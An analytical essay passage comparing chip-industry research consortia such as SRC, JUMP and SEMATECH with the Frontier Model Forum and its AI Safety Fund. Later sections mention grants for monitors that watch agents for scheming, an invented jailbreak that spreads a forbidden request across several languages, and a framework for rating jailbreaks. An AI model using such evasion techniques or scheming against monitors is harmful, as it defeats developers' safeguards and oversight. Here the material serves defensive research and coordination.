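The council published two proposals for spending such a fund. The industry proposed up to six "Focus Centers", each covering one of six areas of the roadmap and receiving about $10 million a year. Chip makers would pay half, equipment and materials suppliers a fifth, the government a fifth, and other companies the rest. The industry wanted the centres to be "financially insulated from the vagaries of Federal technology policies". The centres would look for solutions that chip makers needed two generations ahead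 and begin work on the third.

DARPA proposed to fund only research that would take more than five years to become useful, and to spend at least 20 percent of the money on ideas outside the roadmap. It also thought the members should not have to agree on every project, because they were bound to disagree about unusual ideas. SRC aimed for full consensus among its members.

The two proposals had about the same time horizon in 1996. Two three-year generations took six years, which met DARPA's five-year minimum. But chip makers were already speeding up, and under the 1997 roadmap a new generation would arrive every two years. Two generations would then take only four years, so a centre that kept to the industry's rule would have ended up doing work that DARPA did not want to fund.

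### Four programmes in a row

SRC set up a subsidiary, the Microelectronics Advanced Research Corporation (MARCO), to run the Focus Center Research Program (FCRP). The FCRP opened in 1998, and SRC has replaced it three times, each time after a new competition among universities. *JUMP 2.0 Overview* (Younkin, 2023), a talk by SRC's then president at a DARPA conference, gives the total budgets of the three later programmes. The FCRP figures are for 2004 alone and come from NC State University.

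| | FCRP | STARnet | JUMP | JUMP 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1998–2012 | 2013–2017 | 2018–2022 | 2023–2027 |
| Centres | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Budget | $29 million in 2004 | $202 million | $208 million | $245 million |
| Average per centre per year | $5.8 million | $6.7 million | $6.9 million | $7.0 million |

No programme reached the $10 million a year per centre that the industry had proposed in 1996. American consumer prices rose by about 60 percent between 2004 and 2023, so the average centre's budget fell by about a quarter in real terms.

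The FCRP began with two centres. Berkeley led one, on designing and testing chips, and Georgia Tech led the other, on the wiring that connects transistors. As transistors get faster, the time signals take to travel between them accounts for more of a chip's delay. The Georgia Tech centre therefore looked at replacing some copper wires with light or radio waves, according to the National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003). In 2001 MIT opened a centre for new kinds of transistor, and Carnegie Mellon opened one for circuit design. By 2004 UCLA had opened a fifth, for new materials.

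The FCRP was closer to the industry's proposal than to DARPA's. It aimed to solve the long-range problems in the industry's roadmap, and in 2004 companies paid about two-thirds of the cost and the Defense Department paid the other $10 million. The industry was then asking Congress for $20 million for the following year to match its own contribution, so the programme's funding still depended partly on Congress. The work was spread unevenly among the 31 universities that took part, with MIT and Berkeley each belonging to all five centres.

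STARnet (Semiconductor Technology Advanced Research Network) replaced the FCRP in 2013. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Semiconductor Industry Forms Unique Partnership with Government and Universities* (2013) gives its budget as $194 million over five years, slightly less than Younkin's later total, but does not include the split between DARPA and the companies. Its centres worked on devices that use spin, a magnetic property of electrons (Minnesota), low-energy devices (Notre Dame), new materials (UCLA) and computer architecture (Michigan). Illinois and Berkeley led the remaining two. The sponsors included IBM, Intel, Micron and the defence contractors Raytheon and United Technologies.

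The Joint University Microelectronics Program (JUMP) followed in 2018. The international roadmap had ended in 2016, so SRC could no longer take its topics from it. SRC spent 2017 seeking proposals and chose four centres that each worked towards an application and two that each covered a technical discipline, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. Electronics Innovation Leaps Forward Via Joint University Microelectronics Program*. DARPA paid about 40 percent of the cost and the companies about 60 percent. The companies' share was at the top of the range SRC had given NIST in 2011 for research five to ten years from use.

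DARPA's *Joint University Microelectronics Program* lists eleven companies that helped pay for JUMP. They included Samsung, TSMC and ARM, although SEMATECH had once turned away foreign-owned firms. Only American universities led centres. The eleven also included Raytheon, Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin, which sell mainly to the military, so part of the companies' 60 percent share came from firms whose interests were close to DARPA's.

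At JUMP's planned budget of $200 million, each company's share averaged about $2.2 million a year. In return, each had access to research costing $40 million a year, 18 times as much.

JUMP 2.0 began in January 2023. Georgia Tech leads two of its seven centres, one for AI hardware and one for sensors. The others are led by Columbia (communications), Illinois (distributed computing), UC San Diego (memory and storage), Penn State (packaging, which means joining several chips into one unit) and Cornell (new materials and devices, under Huili Grace Xing). SRC drew the topics from its own Decadal Plan, published in 2020 and 2021, which named five problems for the industry: analogue hardware, memory, communication capacity, security and the energy that computing uses (DARPA, 2021).

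The time horizon stayed about the same. JUMP began in 2018 and, according to ExecutiveBiz, aimed at the years 2025 to 2030. JUMP 2.0 began in 2023 and aims at 2030 to 2035. Most of the benefit of each five-year programme would come after it had ended.

### What a centre can do that a contract cannot

A centre is a team of professors from several universities working under one director on a single large problem. SRC's *Joint University Microelectronics Program 2.0 (JUMP 2.0) Research Announcement* (2021) sets out the rules for centres. The table compares them with the rules for ordinary SRC contracts in 2023. The figures for professors and students are averages calculated from Younkin's totals.

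| | Ordinary SRC contract | JUMP 2.0 centre |
|---|---|---|
| Money per year | $105,000 or $150,000 | $5 million to $7 million |
| People | Usually one professor and one or more students | About 20 professors and 86 students |
| Length | Three years, renewed yearly | Up to five years, with a review halfway |
| Who divides the work | SRC's members, project by project | The centre's director and team |

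The main advantage of a centre is that it can connect kinds of research that usually happen separately. If a chemist on an ordinary contract finds a material that could make memory chips use less power, she can measure it and publish the result. In a centre, a colleague elsewhere can build a device from the material, and another can calculate whether a computer with such devices would run faster. If it would not, the chemist learns this within a year or two rather than at the end of her career. Xing's centre works roughly like this. It uses computer models to choose materials, makes devices from them in fabs at MIT and Cornell, and plans to work with other centres on prototypes.

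The centre also spreads the cost of equipment, the problem that worried the council in 1996. The council had compared a centre of excellence at one university with a network whose members would send wafers and researchers to each other's facilities. It thought a network could help for a generation or two, but that running a complete manufacturing process across several campuses would be difficult. SRC's later centres have all been networks.

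The drawback is that the director decides who takes part. SRC let individual professors submit two-page ideas for JUMP 2.0, but it would not fund them directly. It passed the promising ones to the teams it had invited to write full proposals, and a professor whom no team took on got no funding. SRC did require that at least a quarter of each centre's professors be new to SRC and at least a quarter be early in their careers. These quotas were probably meant to keep the money from going to the same people each time, and they partly address the complaint that SRC's list had narrowed the field.

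Professors in a centre have more security than those on an ordinary contract. At the halfway review, SRC can redirect the research but cannot reopen the competition. Funding still depends on progress and on whether money is available.

### How DARPA and the companies steer

DARPA and the companies wanted different things from the centres. DARPA needed computing for uses such as electronic warfare, secure communications and imaging, and it expected the industry's normal progress to fall short. It also wanted ideas early enough to build its own programmes on them. The companies wanted ways past the obstacles they foresaw, and graduates to hire. In 1996 DARPA also pointed out that universities were cheap and "on neutral ground", which made it easier for rivals to share them.

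The companies and DARPA chose the final themes for JUMP 2.0 together, and reviewers from both read the proposals. A Governing Council made the final choice of centres. SRC told applicants that scientific merit would count most, followed by novelty and then the needs of the companies and DARPA.

Each centre then had to set goals that its sponsors could check. The four centres that work on whole systems each chose a "grand challenge" with a numerical target. Columbia's centre aims for wireless links that carry more than 10 trillion bits a second and use less than a trillionth of a joule per bit. At those limits, a link would use 10 watts, about as much as an LED light bulb. The council had warned in 1996 that tying research too closely to manufacturing targets would pull it towards the near term. The new goals partly address this concern, since the professors propose them and they concern what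 a system can do, not how a factory runs.

Once the research is under way, companies follow it mainly through their liaisons. JUMP 2.0 had 251 liaisons in 2023, or about 36 for each centre. DARPA has assigned one of its programme managers to each centre as a mentor. The mentors attend the yearly reviews, join the sponsors' discussions and look for ideas that could start a new DARPA programme.

DARPA has an advantage over the companies because it can pay for a much larger project on its own if it likes an idea, without persuading 11 companies that the idea is worthwhile. A company can also do this with its own money, but the centre's other members see the results just as early. The companies' strongest means of control is probably the threat to stop paying, since they cover more than half the cost.

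The two sides' interests overlap most clearly in training. SRC and NSF agreed to spend $9.9 million over five years on research placements for more than 600 undergraduates, in subjects that match the seven centres. Only American citizens and permanent residents can apply. Younkin said this would help defence companies, many of which can hire only citizens for secret work.

### From a centre to a product

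The best example of a centre's result reaching a sponsor comes from JUMP. Its ASCENT centre built a package that embeds a chip in a sheet of glass and includes an antenna for very high radio frequencies. The glass acts as an interposer, a thin layer that carries the connections between chips. According to Younkin, ASCENT transferred this technology to SHIP, a Defense Department programme for advanced chip packaging.

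The evidence for this link is weak. It is one line on a slide that SRC's president presented at DARPA, which had helped pay for the work. It gives no detail on what ASCENT handed over, whether SHIP used it or whether any military equipment contains it. The transfer probably took place, because DARPA's staff would have been well placed to notice a false claim about their own department, but it would be only the first step towards a product.

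Younkin also pointed to research at San Diego on hyperdimensional computing, and said Intel's research laboratory had presented it as a success story. Hyperdimensional computing represents information as very long strings of numbers. The example shows that Intel was interested in the research, but it isn't evidence that Intel sold a product based on it.

He credited the centres with a much larger effect on DARPA's own research. His slides list nine DARPA programmes under STARnet and seven under JUMP as examples of long-range work "that drives new DARPA programs". The slides do not link any programme to a particular centre or idea. DARPA's programme managers talk to many researchers outside SRC, and some of these programmes might have started without the centres.

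It is too early to expect many products from JUMP, because SRC estimates that a discovery takes 10 to 12 years to come into use. A result from 2020 would reach the market in about 2030. But the FCRP's first discoveries should have reached products by about 2010, and its sponsors have had plenty of time to identify those products.

No independent evaluation of the four programmes seems to exist. SRC counts their output instead. By 2023 STARnet had produced 6,808 publications and 90 patents, and JUMP 6,224 publications and 20 patents, with more still to come from JUMP. These totals don't measure what the funding added, since many of the papers would probably have appeared anyway under another grant.

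The sponsors' willingness to pay for a fourth programme is better evidence that they valued the first three. The evidence from SEMATECH is stronger, because its members kept paying after the government stopped, whereas DARPA has supported the centres for most of their history. No one knows how many of the companies would pay for the centres without DARPA.

### A federal institute that lasted a year

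SRC soon experienced the effects of losing federal money. In 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS Act, which provided $39 billion for chip factories and $11 billion for research. The Department of Commerce chose SRC in November 2024 to run one of the research bodies and awarded it $285 million in January 2025. The institute, SMART USA, was to develop digital twins for chip manufacturing.

A digital twin is a computer model of a machine or factory that keeps updating itself with data from the real one. An engineer can test a new temperature for an etching machine on the model first, which saves the wafers that a bad guess would ruin. As an applicant, SRC estimated that the technology could cut development and manufacturing costs by more than 35 percent and improve yields by 40 percent.

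More than 100 companies and universities signed up for the SMART USA institute. It expected to have over $1 billion, including more than $770 million in matching contributions, so the government's share was about 27 percent. In June 2025 the institute invited proposals for projects starting on 1 January 2026.

The Commerce Department cancelled the award on 10 December 2025, three weeks before that date. It cancelled "for convenience", under a standard clause that lets the government end a contract without alleging failure. The institute's spokesperson said the government had told the institute that it had met all its performance targets, according to Plant Services' *$285 million in federal CHIPS Act funding cancelled* (2025). Commerce officials later told GAO that the award did not fit the new administration's priorities. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) reports that the institute closed in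 February 2026 and that SRC laid off more than two-thirds of its employees. The department had paid out $17.3 million.

SRC's institute could not survive losing a quarter of its planned budget, although SEMATECH had survived losing half. SEMATECH chose to give up its federal money and had two or three years to prepare. By then its members had been paying dues for seven years and could judge what they were getting. The institute had no finished research to show, and much of its matching money was presumably conditional on the federal award or came as equipment and staff time. A small federal share can therefore be essential if the other contributors have promised to pay only alongside it.

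### What happened to the other CHIPS Act research bodies

SRC was not the only organisation to lose an award. By GAO's count, the Commerce Department cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion for research. Of that, $7.4 billion was a single award to Natcast, a non-profit that was setting up the National Semiconductor Technology Center. According to CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, this centre resembled SEMATECH more than anything else the Act created. Natcast had registered 200 members, who would have shared its facilities for research and prototyping.

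In August 2025 the department told Natcast that the government had created it illegally and that the agreement was void. Natcast dismissed its staff and closed the next month, after $64.1 million had gone on closing costs such as leases. The department now plans to run the centre itself. It published a charter in April 2026, but a month later its officials had not yet spoken to the Defense Department, the Energy Department or NSF, which are all supposed to be members.

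A third programme, for advanced packaging, had made three awards of $100 million each. The department cancelled one in April 2026 and had not decided by July what to do with the other two. NIST's own laboratories were still running 64 of their 65 projects in May.

The department has since put research money into individual companies in exchange for shares. It made three such awards worth $900 million, including one to xLight, which is developing a new light source for lithography. In July 2026 the Department of Commerce (2026) announced letters of intent with seven more companies, worth $874 million. Such research could still help the whole industry if the companies sell what they develop to every chip maker, as SEMATECH's suppliers did. But rival firms do not choose the problems together, and they have no right to the results. GAO found that the department had no detailed plan for meeting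 the law's requirements for the research centre and the packaging programme, and the department agreed to write one.

### SPARC and what follows JUMP 2.0

SRC went back to a smaller programme that depends mainly on its members. In 2026 it launched the Semiconductor and Packaging Advanced Research Consortium (SPARC) with 21 projects and more than $13 million, according to the trade journalist Mark LaPedus. Member companies chose the priorities, which range from new transistors to packaging. SRC's members now include AMD, Intel, Micron, Samsung and TSMC.

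The first round of SPARC is worth less than 5 percent of the cancelled federal award. If all the projects last three years, annual spending will be a little over $4 million, less than for a single JUMP 2.0 centre. The average project would receive about $206,000 a year, more than an ordinary SRC contract in 2023.

Some of the projects are grouped, which gives SPARC a little of what a centre offers. Purdue University's *Purdue leads a team of five universities to receive $4.05 million* (2026) describes a group of five three-year packaging projects, which accounts for nearly a third of SPARC's initial funding. Purdue had also been the lead university in the digital-twin institute.

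JUMP 2.0's five years end in December 2027, and neither SRC nor DARPA seems to have announced a successor. SRC published the call for proposals for JUMP 2.0 just over a year before the centres opened. On the same timetable, it would need to publish a new call by the end of 2026 for the next centres to open in January 2028. A gap between programmes would most affect students who have recently started a doctorate in one of the seven centres, since many of them will need funding beyond 2027.

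## 2023 to 2026: the Frontier Model Forum and its AI Safety Fund

Members' fees fund the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), so it cannot lose a federal award as SRC did. Those fees are very small by the chip industry's standards. The FMF mostly brings together safety staff from competing AI developers, finds out what they agree on and publishes it. A separate fund, the AI Safety Fund (AISF), pays for outside research and had made 23 grants by the end of 2025.

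### Members, money and votes

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the FMF's *Publications* page, and the FMF still had those six members in June 2026. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, previously ran the AI work at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies with a "frontier" model, which its *Our mission* page defines as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. This excludes a developer that is a year behind its rivals. The forum's *Membership* page also requires applicants to publish their guidelines for evaluating risk, show that a safety review can delay or stop a release, and support outside research. They must also commit to help pay for the forum's work for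 at least three years, compared with the four years to which SEMATECH's founders committed.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six members split the 2025 figure equally, each paid $500,000, half of what SEMATECH charged its smallest members. Siviq, a website that compiles data on non-profits, lists the same 2024 revenue for the FMF, but expenses of $1.03 million. Programmes took between 55 and 61 percent of spending in the two years, so the FMF spent roughly $600,000 on them in 2024.

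Each member has one seat on the board. In late 2025 four of the six representatives worked mainly on policy, among them OpenAI's head of national security policy and Anthropic's head of global affairs. The other two were Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer and a director in Amazon's cloud business. This board suits an organisation that mainly publishes common practices, but it would be an odd choice to judge research proposals. SRC left that job to technical experts from its member firms.

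According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose* page, the founders also planned an advisory board of people from a range of backgrounds to help guide its strategy. The annual report, published more than two years later, names only the six company representatives. Congress's advisory council for SEMATECH was also slow to start.

### The AI Safety Fund

The founders announced the AISF in October 2023, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. They promised more than $10 million together with four philanthropic partners: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The announcement did not break the total down by donor, so the companies' own contribution may have been much smaller than the total.

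The fund's main purpose was to develop new evaluations, which test what a model can do, and new methods of red teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran the fund.

Meridian announced the first round in April 2024. It approached particular researchers instead of holding an open competition, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Twelve recipients shared $4 million, an average of about $333,000 each. They worked on tests for biological risk, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities and ways to spot deceptive behaviour by AI systems.

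The fund paid only for research on deployed models, so no member company had to show outside researchers an unreleased one. This rule probably made the fund easier for the companies to accept, but it also meant that grantees could find a model's dangers only after its release.

The second round was an open competition. In November 2024, the AI Safety Fund published a request for proposals on biosecurity (*RFP*, 2024). Suggested topics included whether a model could help someone hide work on a biological weapon, and how to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so that users cannot easily restore it. On the same day, the fund issued a cybersecurity call for realistic tests of AI attacks and for uplift studies, which compare people who work with an AI system to people who work without one. In December, it added a call for research on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision,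 and on ways to identify AI-generated media.

Grants in the first two calls ranged from $350,000 to $600,000, and those in the third were capped at $500,000. Projects could last up to a year. The fund received more than 100 proposals. In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients, who shared more than $5 million.

| Grantee | Project |
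|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Monitors that watch AI agents for scheming |
| California Institute of Technology | AI detection of "protein mimetic" biological threats |
| FAR.AI | Measuring the gap between models' safety and their attackers |
| Faculty AI | Automated red teaming for biosecurity |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI-driven experimental design |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of several agents |
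| Morgan State University | Cybersecurity work by people with and without AI tools |
| Nemesys Insights | Benchmark and uplift study on "ICS", probably industrial control systems |
| SecureBio | Tests of whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cyber risks of agents that can operate a computer |
| University of Toronto | How sanctions regulate groups of AI models |

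Judging by their titles, about seven of the projects measure a risk, and three build something to detect or supervise dangerous behaviour. None of the titles mentions removing dangerous knowledge from a model or authenticating AI-generated media, although the calls had invited projects on both.

The average grant was about $470,000 for one year, more than four times what SRC paid per year for an AI hardware project. If applicants requested as much on average as winners received, their requests totaled about $47 million. A shortage of money may therefore have limited the round more than a shortage of researchers did, though nobody outside the review knows how many of the rejected proposals were good.

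### Eleven months to choose

Proposals were due by 20 January 2025 in the first two calls and 31 January in the third. The winners' names came out more than ten months later. By comparison, SRC took six or seven weeks to choose among full proposals in 2023. Part of the delay was probably due to Meridian's winding down, which it announced in June 2025. The FMF then took over the fund.

A delay of that length matters more in AI than it would in semiconductors. A one-year project chosen in late 2025 will finish in late 2026, two years after the fund wrote its list of topics. Chris Meserole told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that many public cybersecurity benchmarks were close to saturation, meaning that models score too highly to be told apart (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Anthropic's Mythos model had just completed every task in one widely used benchmark. A grantee who designed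 a test around the models of early 2025 could easily finish with one that the newest models pass.

### Who set the topics

The founding companies chose the fund's main focus, evaluations and red teaming. Meridian then ran the grants with help from an advisory committee that was to include independent experts, experts from AI companies and experienced grantmakers. The companies could therefore influence the choice of topics, but they had no vote like the one SRC's members have.

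Applicants also had more freedom than SRC applicants. The calls gave topics as examples and welcomed others in the same area, whereas an SRC outline must name a listed need. The AI Safety Fund told applicants that it was independent of its funders and that criticizing them would not rule out a grant.

That independence became harder to guarantee in June 2025, when the FMF took over the fund. The FMF's board consists entirely of people from the companies whose models the grantees study. It may still fund critical proposals, and its second-round winners include Apollo Research and FAR.AI, which look for failures in those companies' models. But the companies can now control the topics more than they could when an outsider ran the fund.

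They have little money left to control. The FMF puts the fund at $12 million, and the two rounds came to about $9.2 million, so at most $2.8 million remained. The true figure may be lower, because Meserole told Congress that the FMF had allocated more than $10 million for research, though this may include grants from its own budget. The FMF plans to spend the remainder on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks", but its *Publications* page, which runs to the end of July 2026, lists no third round. At the second round's average, $2 million would pay for about four more grants.

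### Whether members use the results

The FMF has pointed to two finished products of the fund. The first, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, measures how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. It has 322 questions, many with original photographs and microscope images. The second is a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats from Nemesys Insights. *Latest from the FMF* described the virology test in June 2025 as available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. The bacterial prompts were still awaiting a review of whether publishing them could help someone do harm.

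The FMF's accounts of the two benchmarks do not name any member that has used them. This is weak evidence that none has, because developers usually report such tests in the system cards they publish with new models, and those cards can omit who paid for a benchmark. The virology test is more likely to be in use, since it was finished earlier and SecureBio designed it for this kind of testing.

GAO could count which members had adopted SEMATECH's methods because Congress paid half of the consortium's costs and wanted to know. The AISF receives no public money and has no equivalent auditor. The FMF could fill much of the gap by asking its six members which grantees' tests they now run before a release and publishing the answers.

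Together with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, the FMF also paid for a study of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The FMF planned to give one group an AI model and another only the internet, and to compare how many in each completed a laboratory procedure of several steps. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts was to review the findings and decide when to release them. Sharing the study benefits the members because each has to judge the same risk and none gains an advantage by running the same expensive trial separately.

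### Sharing jailbreaks and warnings

The fund's results are mostly meant for everyone. The FMF's information-sharing agreement, which its member firms signed in March 2025, is the part of its work that most clearly benefits only members. The founders had said 17 months earlier, in October 2023, that they were developing something of the kind.

The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists:

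- vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to break into a developer's systems
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

Suppose one developer discovers that users can get past its filters by spreading a forbidden request across several languages. If it tells the other five, they can test the trick on their own models before an attacker does. The developer loses little by sharing it, because customers do not choose a model for its resistance to one trick. Jailbreaks are therefore a good subject for precompetitive work, as warped wafers were for the Japanese companies.

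Information about capabilities of concern is harder to share, because a company that warns its rivals about what its unreleased model can do also reveals how far ahead it is. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had successfully shared information of the kinds covered, and that this had helped them improve the safety of their models. Its examples were vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols. It did not mention a company warning the others about a dangerous capability, or give figures for how often members shared information.

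The FMF has also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, requests about biology or computer security that could come from a researcher or an attacker. It plans a trial with developers outside the FMF. Including them makes sense for safety, since an attacker who fails with one model can try another. But it would also give outsiders something that members now pay for, and SEMATECH's members complained when their consortium did that.

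The channel does not replace reports to governments. In its slides for a NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the FMF distinguished continuous, voluntary sharing from the formal notice a company may have to give an authority after an incident. The FMF takes no part in formal notices. It also warned against rules under which voluntary sharing would accidentally trigger a duty to report. Companies would probably share less under such rules, although a regulator might reply that it most needs the information companies would rather tell only each other.

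### Writing down common practice

By July 2026 the FMF had published 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports. The technical reports cover frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which a developer says which capabilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them, and what safeguards it will add if a model reaches them.

These publications mostly record what members already do. The Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) outlined current approaches and listed standard methods for assessing capabilities as something members were still developing. Two companies could therefore set similar thresholds but disagree about whether similar models had crossed them. The chip makers in I300I had begun with a single test method to avoid this kind of disagreement.

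Members made more progress on biology, where a working group of company and outside experts met every two months. In March 2025 the group produced a scheme that sorted biological test results into those that could be made public, those to share only with trusted experts and those to keep private. In May a brief described an emerging consensus on when a model's biological skills call for further tests or stronger safeguards.

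The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that all six members have published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. This is only partly due to the FMF. It requires members to publish guidelines on risk, but developers had also promised governments such documents in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

### A common scale for jailbreaks

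The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, published in the second half of 2026, presents the Forum's most specific tool so far, a way to compare how dangerous different jailbreaks are. A company that receives many jailbreak reports can use it to fix the worst first, and two companies can use it to compare their findings.

An assessor scores each jailbreak in four categories and combines the scores into a tier. Two of the categories, capability gain and capability scope, cover what the jailbreak unlocks. The other two, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, cover how easily someone could use and find it.

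A jailbreak can score high in one category and low in another, as in this invented example with scores from 0 to 3. Jailbreak A is a sentence anyone can paste, but it only gets the model to explain a well-known old virus. Jailbreak B takes an expert weeks to develop, but it gets the model to write working attacks on many kinds of system.

| | Gain | Scope | Ease of deployment | Ease of discovery | Sum |
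|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| B, after someone posts it online | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

A simple sum would rank A and B equally, though most security teams would worry more about B, so the rule for combining scores matters as much as the categories. The last row shows that a rating can also go out of date overnight.

The FMF still has to find out whether different assessors reach similar ratings. If two assessors each sorted 100 jailbreaks evenly into four tiers, they would agree on about 25 by chance. If they agreed on 60, they would have reached 35 of the 75 possible agreements beyond chance, or 47 percent, which is not enough for one company to rely on another's ratings. The FMF also plans to check that higher ratings correspond to greater risk. It is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

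Anthropic had already published a draft scale, which it worked on with the partners in its Glasswing cybersecurity project. Mitchell (2026) reported on the draft in early July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. It is unclear how much the FMF's version draws on Anthropic's. Representatives of five member companies praised the FMF's framework at its release, and Meta was the only member not represented.

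The framework resembles SEMATECH's cost-of-ownership model, which was also a shared method that each company could apply to its own private data. The FMF's framework is too new to tell whether members will adopt it as widely.

### Side by side with the chip consortia

The table compares the three bodies on the points that mattered most in the chip industry.

| | SRC | SEMATECH | FMF and AISF |
|---|---|---|---|
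| Money | About $37 million a year in members' fees in the late 1990s | About $200 million a year, half of it public | FMF $3 million in 2025; AISF $10–12 million in total |
| Dues | Set by programme, partly according to company size | 1 percent of chip sales, from $1 million to $15 million | About $500,000 per member on average |
| Staff on loan | Some, at SRC and on campuses | 212 assignees in March 1991 | No scheme announced |
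| Who controls topics | Members write the list and choose projects | Members, through the board and technical advisers | Meridian with expert advisers, then the FMF |
| Rights to results | Free licence for every member | Members' head start, until 1991 | Grantees should prefer open release |
| Students | Members recruit from SRC projects | Indirectly, through university centres | No hiring scheme; 4 of 11 second-round grants went to universities |
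| Proof of use | SRC's own examples, 10 to 12 years after discovery | GAO's interviews and surveys of members | FMF's own statement on shared information; no named user of a grant |

The FMF's lack of staff on loan from its members is probably a bigger difference from SEMATECH than the money, because SEMATECH's members relied on such staff to bring results back to their companies. FMF working groups do bring together specialists from rival companies, which was valuable in itself at SEMATECH. But these specialists meet every two months and otherwise work in their own offices, so they do not run experiments together.

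The AISF also does little for recruitment, which SRC considered its most effective way of transferring technology. A one-year grant covers only a fraction of a doctorate, and seven of the 11 second-round winners are not universities. The fund may still help people stay in the field. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio's AI team tripled in size in 2025, but does not indicate how much of that growth was due to the fund.

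The licences differ partly because the aims differ. SRC's members wanted the right to use inventions in products they sold. The AISF wants as many developers as possible to run the same safety tests, including those that pay nothing, and asks grantees to justify any limit on access. Developers that pay nothing would be free-riders in an ordinary consortium. Their use of the results is the purpose of the AISF's research, but it also gives members less reason to fund more of it.

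### What 1 percent would raise

SEMATECH's dues, set at 1 percent of revenue, offer a way to judge the size of the fund. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue in 2025 at more than $20 billion, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026), so its dues at that rate would be more than $200 million a year. The AISF started with just over $10 million in total from four companies and four donors, an amount OpenAI alone would pay in less than three weeks.

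The comparison with SEMATECH overstates what OpenAI would owe, for two reasons. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, which is more than a fast-growing company earned over the year. SEMATECH also capped its dues at $15 million a year, so OpenAI would owe that instead of $200 million. Even $15 million is more than all contributors combined have put into the AISF. If all six members paid the maximum, the FMF would have $90 million a year, 30 times its 2025 revenue, without adjusting the cap for inflation since the 1980s.

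### What the comparison leaves out

The largest omission is the safety research that the six companies do themselves. There seems to be no public total for their spending on it, but it is surely far larger than the FMF's budget, since $3 million would pay for only a handful of senior AI researchers. Chip makers also did most of their research in-house while they belonged to SEMATECH, but Webre could estimate how much of it went on manufacturing, and so how much SEMATECH would add. Without a similar figure for AI safety, nobody can tell whether the FMF's members are neglecting the subject or working on it separately.

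Dollar figures also leave out in-kind contributions, such as the hours that members' specialists spend in working groups. Security experts from several of the companies contributed to the jailbreak framework, and their time does not appear in the FMF's accounts.

Members also fund outside safety research through other channels, and for OpenAI, at least, the Forum has not been the main one. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which has raised £27 million from partners including Microsoft. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, or roughly $7 million, which is more than the AISF awarded in its second round. The project received over 800 applications from 466 institutions and has announced its first 60 grantees.

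## 2026: would a research consortium work for AI safety?

In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the Frontier Model Forum's six members, began planning a second body with more authority. They modelled it on the policing of stockbrokers, so it would mainly set safety standards and check whether companies meet them. A consortium that did the underlying research would be a different organisation. The chip makers' experience gives reasons both to want one and to doubt that it would work.

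### The plan for a standards authority

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-wide standards body. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), he wanted the US government to back it, either as a partnership with industry or as a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them and fines those that break the rules. Federal law requires nearly every firm that deals with the public to join, and a government agency supervises FINRA.

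Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing a standards body when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for the industry to slow down, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the talks three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

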